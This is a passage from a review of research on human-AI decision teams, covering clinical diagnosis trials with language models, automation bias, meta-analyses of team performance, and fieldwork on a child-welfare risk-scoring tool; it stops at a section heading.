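Language models can discuss a whole case, and many now outscore doctors on written cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 and the others only the usual references. The physicians with GPT-4 scored barely higher than those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group.

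One possible reason was that the doctors did not know how to question it. In 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases with a customised version of GPT-4 in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The model analysed the case, compared its diagnoses with the doctor's, and listed arguments for and against each diagnosis. Of 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's analysis first and 43 gave their own answers first.

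*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reported a larger gain from AI assistance, measured by how often the right diagnosis was among a clinician's top three. The clinicians without AI had no other references to consult, which probably made the AI look more useful.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
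| Goh and colleagues (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (average score) | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% |
| Nephrology trial (right diagnosis in top three) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The AI alone scored highest in all three trials, although in Everett and colleagues' trial its lead over the assisted doctors could be due to chance. None of the trials showed complementarity, which is hard to achieve with written cases. Whoever writes the case has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include, so the doctor has no information that the AI lacks.

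The 75% in Everett and colleagues' trial came from the 43 doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis. Their rise to 82% may therefore be partly due to looking at the case a second time. On the final diagnosis and next steps, their scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Fourteen of the 43 doctors never asked the AI a question, but all 14 changed their answers.

The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it looked. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. They suspect the AI anchored on what the doctor had typed. A doctor who sees their own guess in the AI's list may take it as confirmation, which is the double counting that Amin and colleagues modelled.

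### Planted errors and natural ones

High average scores can hide what happens when the model is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a mid-2025 experiment that measured this with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors received six written cases. Half could consult ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and the other half could consult recommendations with serious errors inserted in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

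Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the affected cases.

The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, but their design cannot quite establish that because no group worked without AI. Even a doctor who spotted and ignored every error would have lacked the correct advice that the other group received. The trial shows that a 20-hour course was not enough to make the errors harmless, but it included no untrained doctors, so it does not show whether the course made any difference.

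A 2026 trial with the same basic design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 trained doctors using ChatGPT-5.1. Half saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The others also saw its accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. Three language models of other kinds produced the ratings. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

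The traffic light probably had more effect than the general accuracy figure, since only the light pointed to particular cases, but the trial tested them together. The set-up also favoured the light because researchers had added the errors by hand, so the other three models were unlikely to make the same ones. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, similar models may well make it too, and the light would then be green despite the error.

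Errors that arise naturally are a fairer test, though researchers have to wait for them. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it.

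The assistant also ran unseen during the other consultations, which let Cusacovich and colleagues estimate how often doctors would make the same mistake as the AI by coincidence. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 38.8% of the time if the suggestion was hidden and 55.8% if it was visible. The difference could be due to chance, but the method is valuable because, without the hidden suggestions, all 55.8% would have looked like overreliance, when most of it was probably coincidence. The gain in accuracy calls for caution because the doctors without AI had no reference books and one of the study's authors works for the assistant's maker.

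### Citations and reasoning for experts

Kim and colleagues found that links to sources made online participants less likely to accept wrong answers. Doctors can judge sources better, but they can also misjudge them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 dermatology physicians who each answered 16 questions. After each answer, the physicians saw the response of an AI system called CORA, with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

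Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their decisions depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported CORA.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | None did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

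Citations that failed to support the answer therefore worked well as a warning. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up a correct answer about two times in three. People could use Kim and colleagues' mostly accurate sources to spot a wrong answer, which they can't do with a passage that seems to support the wrong diagnosis.

The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. Doctors who were already unsure may have been more likely both to see a passage as supportive and to change their minds. The rating task may also have made doctors read the sources more closely than they would in a clinic, where they might not open them at all.

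Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomised what 101 American radiologists saw as they diagnosed 20 cases each, with images. One group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: a bare answer, a ranked list of five possibilities with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone. The bare answer added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but either of these gains could be due to chance.

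Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors, but their figures on wrong advice give little support for this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a bare answer. With the ranked list, they gave the model's first choice 80.0% of the time.

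The advice also differed in accuracy between groups. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave only an answer, and 65% when it gave a list and only the first item counted. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for these differences. It disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, though that left fewer cases in which AI could make much difference. The experiment is good evidence that step-by-step advice led to better diagnoses, but weaker evidence that reading the reasoning caused the improvement.

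### Real patients

Better answers on written cases may not make patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a 2025 trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients, to use electronic records with or without a language model's help. Among the 9,691 patients enrolled, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the comparison group. After adjustment, the estimate slightly favoured AI, but it was also consistent with no effect. The researchers found no sign that the AI caused harm.

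Treatment failed so rarely that even a useful tool could have lowered the failure rate only slightly. The main result also does not show whether the officers understood the advice or caught its errors, because patients can recover after a wrong diagnosis or get worse after a right one.

In a trial of AMIE, Google's medical language model, cardiologists reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (invented details). *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists supervising the model usually identified these, and that it corrected itself when asked about them. Many were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex. An expert with the patient's file can check a detail like that in seconds, but would find it much harder to notice that a plausible diagnosis is wrong.

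### Programmers' sense of their own speed

Deciding when to use a tool requires knowing where it helps. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether experienced programmers know where AI helps. They recruited 16 people to do 246 tasks on software projects the developers had worked on for years. A random draw decided whether the developers could use AI on each task.

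The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. They kept fewer than 44% of its suggestions, so they were not accepting its output blindly. However, they did each task only once, either with AI or without, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. More practice of that kind might not have corrected their impression.

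The trial was small, its participants knew their code unusually well, and its tools are long out of date. METR began a second experiment later in 2025. It reported in February 2026 that many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, and that some didn't submit the tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but considered its new data too distorted to estimate the speedup. The original finding that developers misjudged AI's benefits therefore still matters more than the 19% figure.

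### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess experts have learned something from a machine that they can use without it. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal numbers for patterns that distinguished the moves it chose from slightly worse ones. They kept the patterns that were rare in human games and that another program could learn from examples.

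Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, with no explanation in words, and finally tried new positions. All four found AlphaZero's move more often than before.

The study had four players and no comparison group, so practice or easier positions could explain some of the improvement. But the players faced new positions without seeing the machine's answer, so they could not have improved just by accepting advice. Chess also makes this kind of learning unusually safe, because AlphaZero's move is almost always better than a human's. A doctor who learned a diagnostic aid's patterns in the same way would also learn its mistakes.

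### Simulated aircraft and spacecraft

Unlike doctors, who usually receive a finished output, crews have to work with a machine while it acts. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, built a simulated surveillance mission for one person and one AI agent, each flying an aircraft. The pair had to identify targets, and could earn more by flying close enough to identify weapons, at the risk of damage. The agent's aircraft was tougher than the person's.

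Sixty people from a university in three groups of 20 took part. One group read a six-page description of how the agent worked, one practised with it, and one did neither. A short quiz then tested whether people could predict the agent's actions, such as whether it would fly to a single nearby target or a distant cluster. The average scores were 1.85 out of 3 for the group that read the description, 1.84 for the group that practised and 1.50 for the group that did neither, differences that could be due to chance.

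The preparation changed how people used the agent more clearly than it changed their scores. Both prepared groups were quicker to send the tougher aircraft after weapons. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent choose its own priorities, while those who had prepared by reading gave it more direct orders. Several people who had not practised said they avoided the automatic mode because they did not understand it. All three groups earned nearly the same number of points on average. Many of those who had prepared by reading gave the agent all the dangerous work, a safe strategy that prevented low scores but also kept them from the highest ones.

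Participants chose how much autonomy to give the agent, so this experiment cannot show which level works best. Seven of them directed the agent's every move and neglected their own aircraft, sometimes losing the round, but they might have done badly at any setting.

Explanations during a mission take attention away from the mission. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* finds that teams often prefer an AI that explains itself only when needed, such as when its confidence is low or an action is risky. This is consistent with an experiment on diagnosing spacecraft faults in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, where people performed worse when the cause of a fault was unclear, and fuller explanations helped most in those cases.

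*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares types of explanation in a moving simulator task. It measures performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference separately, which matters because people may not prefer the design that helps them most, as in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment.

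Students and gamers are easier to recruit than working crews but may react differently. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, students were more willing to use AI than experienced controllers were, and expected it to affect their work more.

### Battle plans in under a minute

The US Air Force has tested planning software with serving personnel. In its DASH 3 exercise in Las Vegas in 2025, seven teams of developers worked with American, Canadian and British operators on "courses of action", such as which route a bomber should take and which aircraft should support it. DVIDS, the US military's news service, reports that the software produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. The best software's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people's.

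These figures compare the best machines with typical human performance, which makes the machines look better than a like-for-like comparison would. They also cover only the time the software takes to make a plan, not the time someone takes to decide whether to use it. If an officer needs ten minutes to check a plan the software made in one minute, the saving is eight minutes, not 18. Approving the plan at a glance would save more time, but the check would be of little use. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers added its effects by hand.

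The published results do not measure what the operators understood. Researchers could have asked them to predict what the software would recommend, or inserted unworkable plans to see who noticed. The evidence on trust consists of remarks from participants. One initially sceptical officer said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. This suggests that the officer viewed the plans critically, but it does not show whether operators could find the part that needed fixing. The organisers reported seeing no hallucinations, so the exercise gave little chance to learn how operators would handle one.

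### Delegating to an AI that shares one's priorities

Some decisions have no correct answer, so researchers cannot use one to score people's reliance on an AI. A medic who cannot treat everyone may have to choose between a wounded attacker and a wounded victim, or between a comrade and a stranger with the same injuries. In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran trials at two British bases to test whether people would delegate such choices to an AI whose priorities resembled their own.

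Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how researchers first worked out each participant's priorities from simulated emergencies with many casualties, on a desktop computer and then in virtual reality. They then showed participants the decisions of a lead "medic" whose priorities did or did not match theirs, and asked whether they would trust this medic enough to delegate to. Participants learned only after the exercise that the medic was an AI.

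Hiding the AI lets the researchers separate the effect of shared priorities from people's feelings about machines, but the trial therefore cannot show whether a medic would delegate to something they knew was an AI. Someone might accept a colleague's decision to treat the victim first and still refuse to let software make the same choice.

People could also delegate for the wrong reason. Lee and See's analogic trust comes from recognising a familiar pattern, and a medic who "thinks like me" fits a very familiar one. Agreement about whom to save first is relevant evidence on questions of values, but poor evidence that the AI can tell which of two patients is bleeding internally. A medic who delegates the whole job has to trust both the AI's values and its diagnoses.

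## What the pooled studies show

Many experiments on human–machine teams were too small to be conclusive on their own. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. To put results such as accuracy and speed on one scale, researchers convert each into a standardised effect size. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary.

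The usual standardized measure of effect size is Hedges' *g*, which corrects for small samples. If individual scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 is a gain of five points and a *g* of −0.2 is a loss of two. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

### Teams and their better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

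| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in creative tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

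Human–AI teams on average beat people working alone but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, so they did not achieve complementarity. The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

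In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either managed alone.

Simple arithmetic explains part of the difference. If people and the AI make their errors independently, then when exactly one of them is right, it will be the person 31% of the time for hotel reviews and 61% of the time for birds. Someone judging hotel reviews should therefore defer to the AI in most disagreements, and needs good evidence to identify the exceptions. Someone judging birds can start from their own answer and benefit from any good advice they recognise.

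The result for creative tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. Teams did better on creative tasks than on decisions, and the difference is statistically significant, but the evidence does not show that they beat the better of the human or the AI alone on creative tasks. MIT Sloan's press release about the research, *Humans and AI* (2024), makes a stronger claim, describing collaborations on many creative tasks, such as summarising social media posts, as often better than people or AI alone.

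Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work may suit teams because it mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can fill in. In most decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. Their average was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

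The overall average poorly predicts how any particular team will perform, because results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. It also gives all measured errors equal weight, although a hospital might accept slightly lower average accuracy from a team that catches a rare but disastrous mistake.

Vaccaro and colleagues write that, on the measures researchers chose, using either people or AI alone would have been better. To follow that advice, an organisation has to know which of the two is better. Researchers learn this from their results, but a hospital would first have to test its doctors and its software separately on the same cases.

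Publication bias could also distort the averages, since researchers and journals may prefer to publish successes. One sign of this bias is that small experiments report larger gains than big ones, as they would if small experiments that failed had gone unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared teams with their better member, and a preference for successes would have made teams look better than they are. They did find the pattern when they compared teams with people alone, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high.

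### What explanations add

In the same data, neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference to how well teams performed. But that analysis compared experiments that used explanations with others that didn't, and those experiments differed in many other ways. Comparing people who did and did not see explanations within the same experiment is more informative.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results from 27 articles on tasks where people sort cases into categories. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) People who had an AI's answer with an explanation did better than people who had no help, by 0.52 standard deviations. They did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the AI's answer alone, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16, so most of the benefit came from the answer. If scores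 have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a difference of 0.09 is less than one percentage point.

The small gain from explanations also depended on the quality of the studies. Haag rated each study's *risk of bias*, the risk that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result.

| Risk of bias | Gain from adding explanations to the AI's answer |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
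| High | 0.28 |

The gain in the low-risk studies could easily be due to chance. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, so the 0.28 figure is imprecise, but chance would not readily explain the differences between the three groups.

Common weaknesses included unclear methods of assigning people to groups and the removal of participants after assignment. Removal can bias the results. For example, if some participants find the explanations confusing and click through the cases at random, excluding everyone who seems inattentive removes more of the people whom the explanations hurt, which makes the explanations look helpful.

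An earlier meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer et al., 2022), found no effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's predictions. It included only nine articles, so it could have missed a gain as small as Haag's.

The kind of explanation did not clearly matter either. The gain was 0.11 for explanations that showed which features had influenced the AI, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for explanations of what would have changed the answer. These differences could be due to chance. Haag suggests that what matters is how well an explanation fits the task. Haag did not sort the studies by whether the explanation let people verify the answer, which is the test Fok and Weld would apply.

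Haag also left out experiments in which people saw explanations only after making a decision, to help them with later cases. The average of 0.09 is therefore weak evidence about whether explanations can teach people where a system fails.

### Feedback and the chance to learn

Most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) recorded how each of the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 results was set up. Only ten gave participants the right answers, known as *outcome feedback*, during the main task. A typical study had one session, 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. If an AI is right 80% of the time, it makes about six errors in 30 cases, and without feedback a participant can't be sure which answers are wrong.

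Berger and colleagues then compared how far teams fell short of, or exceeded, their better member.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Average *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

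A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the statistical model. The interval for teams with both explanations and feedback includes zero, so those teams may not have beaten their better member. The evidence is stronger that teams with explanations did better with feedback than without it, by 0.60, though the interval for that difference ran from 0 to 0.94. Feedback made no clear difference for teams without explanations.

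Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. A doctor who sees what an AI aid responded to, and later learns the diagnosis, can start to notice which reasons tend to accompany mistakes. Without the diagnosis, the doctor may find a bad reason as convincing as a good one.

These results are correlational, because none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Researchers who gave feedback may also have made other choices that helped. Berger and colleagues list only four of the ten studies with feedback as also using explanations. One of the four, Bansal and colleagues' experiment with reviews and law questions, deliberately used an AI about as accurate as its participants. Similar accuracy gives a human–AI team a better chance of outperforming both the person and the AI alone, with or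 without feedback.

Berger and colleagues checked for such problems by adding other features of the studies to their analysis, one at a time. Feedback was still associated with better results in all 12 versions of the analysis. This is reassuring, but statistical adjustment can do little to separate the effect of feedback from the effects of everything else that the four studies have in common.

An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning people to four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback. Everyone would see the same cases and the same AI, whose errors would follow a pattern that people could in principle notice. Everyone would then judge new cases without feedback, to test what they had learned. The researchers would also need to test people alone and the AI alone on the new cases. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should help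 more when people also get feedback, and the group given both should have the best chance of beating the AI.

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues varied outcome feedback and how much people could see of the model's workings. Feedback had the larger and more reliable effect on how far people moved their own estimates towards the AI's. But moving towards the AI's estimates does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

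Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with a language model and then answer again. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. With feedback after each conversation, people came to side with the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to prefer the helpful model. The questions were hard to answer unaided. People in a trial run got only 47% right, no better than guessing between the two options, so participants had little ability to judge the model's answers themselves.

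This is good evidence that people need feedback to learn whether to trust an assistant at all. But for a team to do better than either the person or the AI alone, the person has to know *which* of the AI's answers to trust. Jones and colleagues did not test whether people could learn this, which probably takes many more than five cases.

Feedback also has to be accurate and timely, and cases need visible features that tend to accompany the AI's errors. A programmer can often run the code and see at once whether it works, but a doctor who screens healthy women may wait years to learn that a scan the AI left unmarked contained a cancer.

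### Whether participants could have decided well

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) make a more basic criticism in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*. They argue that researchers can call a decision biased or poor only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Like Fok and Weld, they judge a decision by what the person could have known at the time.

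Their main example is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays. The researchers tell participants that the AI is 80% accurate but not how often flights are late. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones (the other numbers here are invented). If half of all flights are late, a predicted delay is correct 80% of the time. If only one flight in ten is late, a predicted delay is correct about 31% of the time. A participant who doesn't know how often flights are late can't tell whether to heed the warning. If the researchers then count following a wrong warning as overreliance, they are blaming participants for lacking information the study didn't give them.

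Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. In 39, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of those 39 studies gave participants enough information in every condition, and another three did in some conditions. In 25 of the 39, the researchers also judged participants by a standard that didn't match how they were paid. For example, someone paid a flat fee but scored on accuracy has no financial reason to spend longer on a hard case.

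The criticism does not make the averages wrong. If researchers randomly give some people an AI's advice and those people score higher, the advice helped. The teams in the 106 experiments did, on average, score below their better member. But the shortfall does not show that people are bad at using AI, because even a perfectly rational participant might have fallen short with the same information. Hullman and colleagues recommend comparing people's scores with the best score possible with that information, which few researchers do. Some researchers treated 100% accuracy as possible when it was not.

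However, people at work often lack the same information. A doctor may not know how often a new aid is wrong on patients like hers. The averages may therefore reasonably describe what happens when an organisation gives people a tool and tells them little about it, but they are a poor guide to how well people could do if they knew the system's record and learned from their mistakes.

### From older classifiers to the models of 2026

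Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were classifiers and other older kinds of AI, since its search ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT. In October 2026, the same researchers published an analysis limited to generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used language models to find papers, decide which to include and extract the numbers. The analysis covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes and has almost no overlap with the 2024 set.

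| | Older systems (2024 analysis) | Generative AI (2026 analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The main pattern therefore held for generative AI, which helped people, but the teams still did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The apparent increase in the shortfall means little, because the intervals overlap and the figure shrinks to −0.20 without eight unusual experiments. The estimate also uses only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because most researchers did not measure how the AI performed alone.

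The AI used for the analysis could have made mistakes. A model from a different company rechecked samples of 30 papers. Its decisions matched 90% of the original ones on abstracts and 83% on full papers, and it found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks used equally small samples.

Results were better in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, whether compared with people working alone or with the better of the person and the AI working alone. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues had too few such experiments to tell whether dividing the task helped. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone. But that finding comes from comparing different experiments, so it does not overturn Haag's small figure, and neither result shows what would happen if a designer added explanations to a particular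 system.

The newest models are probably under-represented even in this analysis, because it includes only peer-reviewed papers, and experiments take time to run and publish. If newer models are better than people at more tasks, more teams will be in the situation where older experiments found the largest losses. People would then add less by giving a second opinion on every answer, and might add more by doing the parts the AI does badly.

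The older averages are least informative about agents. According to Berger and colleagues, all 370 effect sizes came from laboratory or online settings, and only two involved a system that carried out its own solution unless a person vetoed it. An air-defence crew or a programmer who lets a coding agent run may work this way. Their main difficulty is often knowing when to step in, which experiments on accepting or rejecting finished answers do not measure.

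## Field studies and interviews where AI systems are in use

The experiments behind these averages usually lasted a single session. At work, people may use the same system for years, compare notes with colleagues, and answer to managers who have their own views on how staff should use it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that researchers have to spend time in workplaces to see how deadlines, scarce resources and organisational pressure affect people's decisions. Fieldwork can also show what people work out about a system when nobody explains it to them.

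### A risk score for child-welfare calls

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports that a child may be abused or neglected, a call screener recommends whether the county should investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical model to help, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses county records about the people in the report, such as criminal and child-welfare records, to produce a score from 1 (low risk) to 20 (high risk).

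The first version of the tool estimated two things for each child: the chance that the county would later remove the child from home, and the chance that someone would report the child again. Screeners saw only the highest score any child received on either, so they could not tell from a score of 17 which child it belonged to or why it was high. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, though a supervisor could override this.

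In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied screeners' decisions during a period when some of the scores they saw were wrong because a software fault read certain facts about families as zero. Using records of 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017, they recalculated the scores and compared them with what screeners had seen and decided. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to show how screeners responded. Deliberately showing screeners wrong scores in an experiment would have been unethical, since a wrong score might leave a child in danger.

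The tool influenced decisions. The county investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after the launch, but the share investigated among referrals the model would rate as mandatory rose from 58% to 71%. But screeners did not always follow the score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, the county was about equally likely to investigate however low the displayed score was.

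Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. The county investigated 57% of the cases that the tool wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases with that label, so staff did reject wrong labels more often. At lower scores, they showed little sign of noticing when the tool had overrated a case. They may have been more willing to risk an unnecessary investigation than to miss a child in danger.

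The outcomes of the investigations suggest that many of these decisions were sound. Among investigated cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, caseworkers provided services in more than half of those whose score was too low, but in only 15% of the others.

These findings don't show that screeners knew when a score was wrong. They could still read the family's records and had heard the caller. A screener who saw a long history of neglect and recommended an investigation would have corrected the tool's mistake without noticing it. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that the screeners had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People who started the job later might rely on the score more.

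Screeners also reduced the tool's racial disparities, whether or not they meant to, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). One worker said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in disparities after the tool's launch. Both findings can be true, because screeners' decisions can be fairer than the tool's would be alone but no fairer than their own were before they had it.

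### How screeners worked out what the tool does

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent roughly 37 hours at a child welfare office, watching and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. The office had been using an AI tool for about five years. Most of the staff knew very little about how the tool worked or what data it used. They remembered some training on how to run it and view the score, but few could recall being told which facts it considered.

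The county had deliberately kept this information from staff because it feared they would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. Although the county had published documents about the model online, one screener asked the visiting researchers how the tool worked.

The staff investigated the tool themselves. Screeners read a family's history and bet on what the score would be. They discussed surprising scores with each other in their open office. Some ran the tool twice, with and without a particular relative, to see how that person affected the score. These exercises resemble the prediction tests that researchers use to measure understanding, but the screeners used them to learn.

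Researchers often call such home-made explanations *folk theories*. Sanchez and colleagues note that many use the term interchangeably with "mental model". Kawakami and colleagues compared the staff's theories with the county's published account of the model.

| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More past reports raise the score | It did give past reports a positive weight |
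| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | It did give infants and young children more weight than teenagers |
| More people in a report raise the score | More parents, victims or alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
| More contact with public services raises the score | Some criminal and health records raised it, but it had stopped using welfare records in 2018 |
| The type of allegation makes little difference (only some workers) | It had used broad categories of allegation since 2018 |

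The staff had done well with so little help, and could often predict the score. But their method was better at showing them which factors mattered than how much each one mattered or whether it raised or lowered the score. Large families often have many adults and many past reports, so someone learning by watching scores would have trouble noticing that extra children lowered them. The model had also changed in 2018, so some of what long-serving staff had learned was out of date.

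Workers' theories about the tool did not explain some of its behaviour. One supervisor ran the same case several times and saw the score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information. Experiences like this led some workers to consider the tool unreliable. Another worker told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then saw a score rise after new allegations went into the file.

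Keeping the model secret may not have prevented the manipulation the county feared. One worker believed, correctly, that the type of allegation affected the score, and tried not to "go super crazy on allegations" when entering them, to avoid raising the score unfairly. People can act on a theory of how a model works even if no one has explained it to them, but secrecy makes their theory more likely to be wrong.

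### What screeners knew that the model did not

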